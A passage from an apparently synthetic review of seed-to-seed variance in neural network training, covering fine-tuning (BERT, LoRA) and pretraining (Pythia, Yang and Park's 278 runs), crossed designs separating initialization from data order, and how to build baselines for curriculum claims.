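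Du and Nguyen point out that the standard deviation of scores can miss instability. If one network is right on half the test examples and another is right on the other half, both score 50% and the standard deviation is zero, even though they disagree on every example. Du and Nguyen also calculate pairwise disagreement, the share of examples on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs. Ten BERT runs on RTE scored 71.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 13.8% of the examples.

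These two numbers are more useful together. Suppose a share q of runs get some example right. On a task with two answers, two runs disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single run's result on that example. If errors are independent across examples, then

standard deviation of accuracy = √(d / 2n),

where d is the pairwise disagreement and n the number of test examples. Du and Nguyen tested on half of the RTE development set, or about 139 examples, so the formula gives 2.2 points. The observed 1.8 is no larger, and there is no sign that any of these ten runs was really better than another. When they trained ten more runs with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, disagreement rose only to 17.9%, for which the formula gives 2.5 points. The observed standard deviation was 5.6, so in that group whole runs did seem to be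 better or worse.

The two measures can also rank training methods differently. On MRPC, Mixout, which randomly swaps pretrained values back in during training, had the lowest standard deviation of five methods but the second-highest disagreement. Du and Nguyen found that the measures agree better when training is unstable, so a small standard deviation is a reason to check individual predictions too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the five RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions.

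Runs with similar hidden representations have not necessarily trained well. Du and Nguyen found that failed runs resembled one another more than successful runs did. They had expected this because failed runs barely move away from the pretrained weights they share.

### Fine-tuning current language models

Many researchers now fine-tune large models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The random seed sets the initial values of some of these matrices and usually the data order. Published seed-to-seed spreads for LoRA differ by a factor of about 40.

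At the low end, *AQLoRA* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.19 points for two variants of its method on Qwen2.5-7B, with three runs each. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 to 1.6 points for LoRA on four question-answering and arithmetic benchmarks, using the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The 7.7-point difference that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found is at the high end. They trained a model with more than 20 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. This looks more like an occasional bad run than even scatter, although three runs are too few to be sure. In the low run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share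 of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%. It answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two kinds of statement stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

By contrast, the median reasoning trace was entirely in Greek in all three runs. In this setting, it would be easy to tell if a curriculum changed the language of the reasoning, but not if it changed accuracy by five points.

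The spread also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Across the same 15 seeds, the standard deviations of the two methods differed fivefold. Each seed gave both methods the same initialization and batch order, but there was no sign that seeds good for one method were good for the other (the correlation was −0.36). A spread measured with full fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the spread with LoRA, and a data order that helps one method may not help the other.

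Runs can differ widely even when they share the same initialization. The method in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* uses reinforcement learning to adjust an input image, and every run starts from the same image. The seed changes only the order of the training prompts and the random sampling of the model's answers. On one benchmark, three runs still scored between 68.4% and 83.2%.

Runs with the same seed may also give different results. In *AQLoRA*, three runs of one recipe with an identical seed on a smaller model, phi-1.5, had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.25. The training code did not make the hardware do its arithmetic in a fixed order, and this alone seems to have produced as much variation as changing the seed. Data order may still have mattered, since small early differences can grow, but a single reordering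 with the seed held fixed would be weak evidence of an effect here.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a paper about a competition entry, shows how a single seed can mislead. With the original seed, the error score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, a difference of fourteen items on a test of 1,000. One of the steps was statistically significant when judged by the uncertainty from test items. Three fresh seeds at each of the four training-set sizes gave averages between 0.0397 and 0.0407, and the benefit of more data disappeared. The standard deviation at a given size was only 0.0012 to 0.0038, which most researchers would consider small, but it was enough to produce the apparent trend.

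### Pretraining: steady averages and unsteady answers

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so there are far fewer measurements. The most systematic set comes from *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 runs to the Pythia family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text.

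The seed changed the initial weights and the data order together. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so the sequences themselves also differed between seeds. The resulting spread is close to a random-order baseline but not exactly one.

For most seeds, average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks followed nearly the same path through training. To see whether the models also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the run from seed 0, using Cohen's κ. This measure corrects for agreement by luck:

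κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On two benchmarks of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and a model picks each equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means that the two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. They give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

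This is a lot of disagreement for models with similar scores, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they work differently. If one model gives an option a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they may choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same. Many of these questions are hard for small models, so near-ties could be common. Distinguishing near-ties from larger differences between the models requires comparing the probabilities themselves.

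### How pretraining runs drift apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, made that comparison on the same models. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For models p and p′ that predict the next token s in the same context, it is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / p′(s)],

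summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.13 bits, even though both prefer the same token. For the near-tie above, it is about 0.001 bits.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over 4,662 tokens of held-out text and over pairs of runs, with five seeds per model size. The distance between runs changed in four phases.

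| Training steps | Distance between runs | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token nearly the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context, in different ways |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Getting better at using information from earlier in the text |

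The models' loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs were all getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. The second phase also helps explain why κ was highest early on, because models whose predictions depend little on the context have few ways to differ.

The smallest models never reconverged, and their predictions were about as far apart at the end of training as at the beginning. Untrained models all start close to the uniform distribution, so they are already similar in that sense, but training did not bring the smallest models to a shared solution. The larger models did move back together, even though the five seeds included one of the two abnormal runs at 410 million parameters.

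Agreement between runs also varied widely by kind of word, which the averages don't show. Runs agreed well about frequent words and function words such as *the* and *of*. They agreed less about nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they had started. Near-ties therefore don't fully explain the disagreement. A curriculum's claimed effect on rare words or specialized knowledge has to exceed a larger baseline than a claimed effect on overall loss.

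### Larger pretraining runs

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds to test whether experiments of this size can distinguish between neural network architectures. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on most other benchmarks of this type. On FDA and SWDE, which test extracting information from documents, they varied by up to 9 and 8 points, respectively. The variation remained large when the data order stayed fixed and only the initialization changed. Allen-Zhu concludes that most comparisons between architectures at this scale are statistically meaningless.

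Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) seem less concerned about this variation in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and most of the standard deviations in benchmark scores were below one point. The standard deviation was 0.21 for HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on choosing sensible continuations, and 1.11 for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. It was 2.15, or about two questions, for COPA, which has 100 questions about causes and effects.

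The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. Allen-Zhu's figures appear to be gaps between the best and worst of eight runs. For eight draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages 2.85 standard deviations, so gaps of 1 to 3 points correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 1.1. Madaan and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.41, 0.55 and 0.80 on three benchmarks that both studies used (PIQA, SIQA and the harder version of ARC). HellaSwag was among the most stable measures in both studies. By the same conversion, the 9-point gap on FDA corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.2.

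Madaan and colleagues also note that the seed spread is generally well below the 95% confidence interval calculated from the test questions. However, they compare one standard deviation across seeds with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the seed spread is also multiplied by 1.96, it exceeds the margin on 5 of the 14 tests, including TriviaQA and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. So even in this study, the confidence interval is not a safe upper limit on seed variation.

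The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU's four-option questions, barely above guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Rewriting the test so that models scored the text of each answer instead of its letter raised the average to 37.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.22. When models are guessing, a difference between two runs reveals little about what either has learned, so researchers need to check a test's format before using its seed-to-seed spread as a baseline.

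All ten of these models saw the data in the same order, so their spread comes from initialization and may be smaller than it would be if the order also changed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) may also understate the spread, because it estimates the noise in a model with 1.6 billion parameters by repeating only the last 10% of training, each time on different data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one of the ten, CommonsenseQA, ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%.

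### Is pretraining "largely stable"?

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is "largely stable". For average scores, there is a good case that seed spread is a problem for fine-tuning and that pretraining experiments can mostly ignore it. Chance gains on one benchmark offset chance losses on another, so averaging ten benchmarks removes much of the noise. If a curriculum raised such an average by a full point when reseeding moves it by 0.1, the gain would be worth taking seriously.

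Claims about learned mechanisms are rarely about averages, though. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as parts of speech from the models' internal representations, and found consistent results across seeds. This shows that the information is about equally easy to extract from every run, but not that every run computes or uses it in the same way. They found more variation in narrower behaviours. Measures of gender bias varied considerably between seeds, although they suspect this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Yang and Park's 278 pretraining runs showed a sevenfold range in later generalization, which is another reason not to infer stable behaviour from a stable loss.

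Van der Wal and colleagues found outliers, defined as final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size and task, in only two of the 50 runs. Both were at 410 million parameters, the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Two outliers in the ten runs at that size are too few to estimate a rate, which could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But a researcher who compared one curriculum run with one ordinary run at this size might easily have drawn one of the two as the ordinary run, and would then have credited the curriculum with avoiding a loss spike.

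Such runs are hard to screen out early. Statistics of the weights began to look abnormal long before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

### Typical sizes

The spreads in the table can serve as first guesses. Standard deviations (SD) and ranges are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. Figures from three runs are very rough, because if results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

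| Setting | Runs | Measure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large on CoLA, original recipe (Mosbach and colleagues) | 25 | Correlation × 100 | SD 25.6 |
| The same with the remedy | 25 | Correlation × 100 | SD 1.8 |
| BERT-large on RTE (Du and Nguyen) | 10 | Accuracy | SD 1.8 |
| The same runs | 10 | Disagreement between two runs | 13.8% of answers |
| RoBERTa-large on BoolQ (Zhou, Savova and Wang) | 5 | Accuracy | SD 0.24 |
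| LoRA, 7B model (*AQLoRA*) | 3 per variant | Accuracy | SD 0.11–0.19 |
| LoRA, 0.8B model (*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*) | 3 | Accuracy on four benchmarks | SD 0.9–1.6 |
| LoRA, model above 20B, Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 3 | Average score | SD 4.4 |
| Pretraining, 14M to 410M (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 per size | Agreement on single answers | κ ≈ 0.5 |
| Pretraining, 1.3B (Allen-Zhu) | 8 | LAMBADA accuracy | Range up to 4 |
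| The same model | 8 | FDA, extracting information | Range up to 9 |
| Last tenth of pretraining, 1.6B (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*) | 3 | Average of ten benchmarks | SD 0.1 |
| Pretraining, 7B, fixed data order (Madaan and colleagues) | 10 | HellaSwag accuracy | SD 0.21 |
| The same models | 10 | COPA accuracy | SD 2.15 |

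## Separating the effect of initialization from the effect of data order

A curriculum changes the data order but not the initialization, whereas most of the spreads reported so far come from changing both. It is therefore unclear whether the runs in a random-order baseline should share one initialization and differ only in their shuffles, or whether the initialization should vary too. One initialization would be enough if a given order had the same effect from every initialization, but in most experiments that tested this, the effect varied with the initialization.

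### The crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers choose several initializations and several data orders and train a network on every combination. Write Y_ij for the score of the run with initialization i and order j. Then

Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + (ab)_ij + noise.

Here μ is the average score over all combinations of initialization and order. The term a_i is how much initialization i raises or lowers the score, averaged over orders, and b_j is how much order j raises or lowers it, averaged over initializations. The interaction, (ab)_ij, is the further effect of pairing initialization i with order j, beyond a_i and b_j. The noise is the variation between exact repeats of the same run, caused for example by differences in hardware arithmetic.

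The following invented scores are out-of-distribution accuracies in percent.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | 80 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Initialization 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Initialization 3 | 45 | 55 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The overall average is 50, so a₁ = +10 and b₁ = +5. Without an interaction, the top left run would score 50 + 10 + 5 = 65. It scores 80, so the remaining 15 points are interaction or noise. Order 1 scores 10 points higher than order 3 on average. It scores 25 points higher from initializations 1 and 3 but 20 points lower from initialization 2, so a researcher who had used only initialization 2 would have recommended the wrong order.

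Most seed experiments change both factors together, so they measure only the diagonal of a table like this one. The diagonal scores here, 80, 50 and 20, vary widely, but we cannot tell from them alone whether the spread comes from initialization, data order or both.

The squared deviations of the nine scores from 50 add up to 2,100. Initialization accounts for 600 of this, or 29% (3 × [10² + 0² + 10²]), order for 150, and interaction plus noise for the remaining 1,350. If all nine scores were independent random draws, initialization and order would each account for 25% on average, because each has two of the eight degrees of freedom. This grid therefore contains no real evidence that any initialization or order is better than another in general.

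It also can't separate interaction from noise, because each combination has only one run. If a repeat of the top left run scored 79, the extra 15 points would come from that pairing of initialization and data order, but if it scored 60, they would probably be noise. Telling them apart takes repeated runs or a separate measurement of the noise.

### Crossed fine-tuning runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a crossed design to fine-tune the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four binary classification tasks. For each of three small datasets, they combined each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders, and for a larger dataset they did the same with 15 of each. The initializations differed only in the small classifier on top of BERT, but they contributed about as much to the variance in held-out scores as the data orders did.

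Some of these initial classifiers did well on all four tasks, so a_i seems to be real in this setting. But it may reflect how often runs failed more than what the successful runs learned. Many runs on the small datasets diverged partway through training, and an initialization that made divergence less likely would raise the average on every task.

The effect of such a small layer makes it harder to attribute the following result to data order alone. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned networks to judge whether two objects in an image are the same. The best started from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. After fine-tuning on pairs of squiggles, four of five runs of one architecture also got nearly everything right on handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs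 of objects. The fifth did much worse on all three. With a second architecture, fine-tuned on the characters, two of five runs fell behind in the same way.

Tartaglini and colleagues write that the batching of the data was the only source of randomness, and conclude that the order of examples determines whether a network finds the general solution. However, they also attached a new linear classifier to each network, and such layers normally start from random weights. If the seed also set those weights, the experiment varied both initialization and data order. The BERT results are a good reason not to dismiss the classifier's initial weights, even though they are a small part of the network. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether order alone is responsible.

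*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied initialization and data order separately, with five initializations and three shuffles for each training configuration. The comparison used only three of the five initializations, because the range of five scores tends to be wider than the range of three. Neither factor affected in-distribution accuracy. Out of distribution, the two factors produced similar ranges, often 10 points or more and above 90 in the most extreme case.

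### A lottery over 278 pretraining runs

Yang and Park crossed initialization with data order in pretraining, where initialization applies to the whole network. They trained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears only as an identifier, so a network must learn the cities' relative positions from the statements. These are the runs mentioned earlier, whose later generalization varied sevenfold.

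Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on the new task of giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixes cities from the two groups, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks pretrained without any statement linking the two groups of cities scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization. Of the 278 runs, 62 scored above 0.205, and 15 of those reached 0.30, the threshold for a "good" run.

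The good runs are hard to identify from their loss. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of them, about as many as a random choice would. Scores still varied widely, from 0.078 to 0.453, when Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached the same loss. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final networks, so most of the ranking was already in place at that point in pretraining.

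A baseline of three seeds would probably miss the good runs altogether. Since 263 of the 278 runs are not good, the chance that three random ones include no good run is

(263/278)³ ≈ 0.85.

Suppose a researcher pretrains one network with a curriculum and it scores 0.35, while three shuffled runs score between 0.08 and 0.20. About one shuffled run in 19 reaches 0.30, so three runs are too few to show that shuffling can't produce a similar score. Even with ten shuffled runs, there would be a 57% chance that none reached 0.30.

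To test whether good runs result from the initialization or the data order, Yang and Park took ten seeds from across the whole range of scores, combined each one's initialization with every other one's data order, and pretrained the 90 resulting networks in full. A seed's original score predicted neither the average score of its initialization with other orders (r = −0.12) nor the average score of its order with other initializations (r = 0.02). The best seed's initialization averaged 0.15 with other orders, and its order averaged 0.18 with other initializations. Only two of the 90 networks were good, and the better one scored 0.36, higher than either of the seeds it combined (0.30 and 0.25).

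With ten seeds, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.70 to 0.55. Still, if the two factors had equal and additive effects, both correlations should be around 0.6 in a grid of this size, and if one factor dominated, its correlation should be higher. Both are near zero, which is hard to reconcile with any purely additive account.

Yang and Park conclude that a good run depends on the combination of initialization and data order. Each combination has only one pretraining run, so noise could produce the same pattern, although their reading is the most natural one. If repeating a good run with the same initialization and order gave a mediocre network, calling the pair good would be no more accurate than calling the initialization good. Variation from fine-tuning is probably too small to explain the differences across the grid. Among 43 randomly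 chosen networks, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the typical standard deviation across seeds was 0.021.

The same experiment gives a better estimate of how much the pretraining seed matters compared with the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park first fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with 14 seeds each and attributed 89.9% of the variance to the pretraining seed. However, they had chosen those seven to span the range of outcomes, which inflates the variance between networks. Two of the seven were good, compared with about one in 19 among all the runs. For the 43 randomly chosen networks, the pretraining seed accounts for 73.6% of the variance, so the share left to fine-tuning is more than twice as large. Both analyses treat the pretraining seed as a single factor, so they don't show whether initialization or order matters more.

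### What the seed changes inside the network

The pretraining seed seems to affect fine-tuning through the network's internal representation of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the network during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Feeding in the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 0.17.

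They also transferred representations between runs. They continued to train a poor run on ordinary pretraining text while pulling the activity of its fifth layer towards that of one of the best runs, and kept up the pull during fine-tuning. This raised two poor runs' accuracy on the mixed questions to 0.28 and 0.27. Pulling a poor run towards its own earlier activity didn't help. Training it to imitate the better run's predictions made the two networks' outputs more alike but left accuracy at 0.07.

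The transfer is only partial, since the best runs score at least 0.40 by themselves. Transfer also works in language models, but only in deep layers. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, it raised the weakest of ten seeds from 0.222 to 0.403 on questions that require combining two facts. Pulling the network towards its own earlier activity at the same layer gave 0.256.

Before the transfer, the poor runs predicted the same next token as the good one 81% of the time on pretraining text, so a baseline based only on predictions on such text would largely miss this difference.

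### Why the two spreads do not add

If initialization and data order had separate effects that added up, their variances would add too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the two variances separately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 200 million tokens, five times per condition, and calculated the standard deviation of the final loss.

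| What varied | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization and order | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Order only | 0.0072 |

Adding the variances of the last two rows would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105 when both vary, but the observed value is 0.0082. The crossed model explains how this can happen. Write σ_a², σ_b², σ_ab² and σ_ε² for the variances of the initialization effect, the order effect, the interaction and the noise. The expected variance across runs is then

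- both vary: σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ab² + σ_ε²
- only the initialization varies: σ_a² + σ_ab² + σ_ε²
- only the order varies: σ_b² + σ_ab² + σ_ε².

Changing either factor creates a new combination, so the interaction appears in all three lines. Adding the last two lines counts both the interaction and the noise twice, so subtracting the first line from that sum gives an estimate of σ_ab² + σ_ε². For the language model, this is about 63% of the total variance. Little of it should be hardware noise, because Kim and colleagues ran most of their training on hardware set up to give identical results every time.

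However, five runs are too few to make this calculation reliable. A standard deviation estimated from five runs could easily be off by a factor of two, so 0.0105 is well within the uncertainty around 0.0082. The measurements are consistent with either a large interaction or none. Kim and colleagues found somewhat firmer evidence when they averaged the predictions of several models. Averaging helps only if the models make different errors, and varying either initialization or data order alone gave most of the benefit, with data order helping slightly more.

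In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. That was enough runs to show clearly that the spreads from the separate sources don't add.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
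| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

If the variances added, the last standard deviation would be about 0.47. Instead, each source alone produces nearly the whole spread.

Summers and Dinneen trace this to the instability of training. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both ended up at about 90% accuracy, but they were different networks. Across many runs, such changes produced almost as much variation as all the other sources together. Training also stayed sensitive for a long time. Even when all runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, the final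 spread was nearly as large.

In the most extreme case, any change at all would turn a run into a fresh draw from the same distribution. Every a_i and b_j would then be zero, and the three variances above would be equal. Individual runs would still differ, but no initialization or random order would be better than another on average. The grid of ten pretraining seeds roughly fits this case.

Similar spreads in accuracy don't show that all sources of variation have the same effect on the learned mechanism. Jordan's approximation for the spread from independent errors, which strictly applies only to two-class tasks, gives about 0.22 percentage points for 10% error on 10,000 test images. The observed spreads are barely higher, so the classifiers may differ mainly in which borderline images they get wrong, and almost any disturbance can change that.

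Very small disturbances don't always produce the full spread between runs. In *The FID Lottery*, the image generators' quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.438 between runs when every seed changed. When every seed stayed the same and only the hardware arithmetic varied, it was 0.047, even though the final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size. Changing only the data order gave 0.221, only the initialization 0.294, and only the training noise 0.336. If the variances from these last three sources added, the combined standard deviation would be 0.50, more than the observed 0.438.

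Most scores in the order-only runs were close together, but a few were much worse. An experiment with only two or three reshuffles would usually miss them and underestimate the effect of order.

### Do good initializations carry over?

Because hardware noise is so small for these image generators, a single run per combination can reveal an interaction. *The FID Lottery* crossed ten initializations with 15 pairings of a data order and a stream of training noise. Averaged over the pairings, the initializations' scores differed only slightly, ranging from 34.49 to 35.27. The best initialization came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and most of the ten ranked in the top three for some pairings and in the bottom three for others. The rankings of the initializations under any two pairings had an average correlation of 0.36.

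The pairings carried over even less. Knowing which one worked best from one initialization barely helped predict which would work best from another. In the model, b_j is close to zero here and the interaction is not. A shuffle can clearly make a difference to a particular network without being good in general. Since each pairing combines an order with a noise stream, this grid can't isolate the effect of order, but the results suggest that a lucky order from one initialization is unlikely to be lucky from others.

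This problem mainly affects searches through random orders for a good one. It matters less for curricula, whose designers claim that a rule such as "easy examples first" has some effect across networks. But that claim needs to be tested from several initializations, because a gain from only one could come from an interaction between that initialization and the particular order rather than from the rule.

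### The decoupled Pythia seeds

The PolyPythias collection of language models includes two additional groups of 160-million-parameter models, one intended to vary only the data order and the other only the initialization. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) compared three runs from each group and estimated how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. Literature tended to have more influence early in training, and science and technology later. This pattern was highly consistent across runs when only the initialization was supposed to vary, and somewhat less so when the order varied. Nishida and colleagues suggest that order may matter more than initialization.

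Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the models in the second group had not used different initialization seeds. The models were probably near-repeats of one run, which would explain their close agreement. The comparison still shows some variation from reordering, but it does not measure the effect of initialization.

Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers. The student often came to favour the same animal. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They also trained two replacement models with different initializations, along with a reproduction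 of the original model for comparison.

| What teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two models that share an initialization therefore respond to each other's data more than two that share an order. If every run were an independent random draw, sharing an initialization would make no difference. The initialization apparently still has an effect when the order changes completely, at least in models of this size and by this measure. The result comes from few pretrained models, and the percentages combine many fine-tuning settings, so the exact figures are less informative than the ranking.

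There is no general answer to whether initialization or data order matters more. The two contributed about equally in BERT fine-tuning, initialization mattered more for image generators and subliminal learning, and Kim and colleagues did too few runs to tell.

### Which baseline for which claim

For a claim that a curriculum changed one particular run, the baseline should keep that run's initialization and vary the shuffle. The baseline variance is then σ_b² + σ_ab² + σ_ε², the variation that other orders and repeated runs would produce from the same initialization. If one network trained with the curriculum falls far outside the baseline range, the order probably made an unusual difference to it. This is weak evidence about other initializations, since the interaction between initialization and order may be large.

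A claim that a curriculum usually helps needs a baseline in which both factors vary, with a new initialization and a new shuffle for each run. Ideally, the comparison is paired, so that the curriculum runs start from the same initializations as the baseline runs. The spread of this baseline includes σ_a², which a curriculum can't affect, but enough runs can detect a curriculum's average effect even if it is smaller than the effect of initialization.

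A baseline that varies only the initialization, with one fixed shuffle, can't support either claim. This kind of baseline is easy to create by accident, as *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* did. Suppose the curriculum raises the score by c on average, and the fixed shuffle changes it by b₁. Comparing averages over many initializations then estimates c − b₁, and training more networks makes this estimate more precise without removing b₁. In the 3×3 table, if order 1 were the curriculum, its advantage would be 5 points with order 2 as the only shuffle and 10 points with order 3. Such a comparison can show that two particular orders differ, but not that the curriculum differs from shuffling in general.

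The same problem arises when researchers claim that one exact sequence of examples is better than random ones. They need to train networks on that sequence and on several random sequences, using the same set of initializations for each, then check whether the chosen sequence's average result across initializations stands out from the random sequences' averages. Adding initializations makes each average more precise, but measuring how unusual the chosen sequence is requires more random sequences.

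In fine-tuning, the choice of pretrained network can also affect the result. Researchers usually have only one, so every run in both groups starts from it, which is fine for a claim about that network. But the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variance in Yang and Park's random sample, so a curriculum that helps with one pretrained network may not help with another. Supporting a broader claim requires several networks with different pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned both with the curriculum and with random shuffles.

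## When runs split between two rules

In some tasks, the training data fit two rules and each run tends to end up following one of them. These tasks can test a claim about mechanism almost directly. The variation between seeds is then mainly a split between groups of runs, so the comparison between a curriculum and its baseline should use the share of runs that follow each rule.

### The question-formation test

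In half of the 100,000 training examples for question formation, the network has to turn a statement into a question. In the other half it has to copy the statement, and a marker indicates which task applies. The word-position rule and the grammatical rule disagree only on center-embedded sentences, in which a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and its verb, as in *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. In training, the network copies such sentences but never turns them into questions, so it sees the structure without any evidence about which auxiliary to move. In the out-of-distribution test, the network has to turn 10,000 center-embedded statements into questions. The grammatical rule scores 100% on this test and the word-position rule scores 0%.

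The task comes from a debate in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules yet all learn the grammatical one, which suggests an innate bias. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for the kinds of network with a similar bias. They scored only the first word of each question. For most architectures, that word was one of the two candidate auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so a low score means the network was following the word-position rule.

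They first tested nine types of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word, and trained 100 networks of each type. Among the eight types that could do the training task, median scores ranged from 1% to 78%. One type, a simple recurrent network with a form of attention, had a median of 64%, but its individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%. Those runs differed only in the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the examples. The 73-point gap between the highest and lowest of them was almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight medians. But a range and a median don't show whether the runs form separate groups.

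### Eighty seeds per condition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers with 80 seeds per condition, enough to see the shape of the distribution. They varied the share of copied statements that were center-embedded. The rest were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*. Center-embedded statements encourage networks to learn the grammatical rule, even in the copying task, because predicting their verbs requires keeping track of which subject each verb belongs to. In right-branching statements, nearby words are enough to predict the verbs.

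When the center-embedded share reached 10%, average accuracy on the test jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Accuracy across runs also had two peaks at shares of 90% and 100%, so some runs learned the word-position rule even when every copied statement favoured the other rule.

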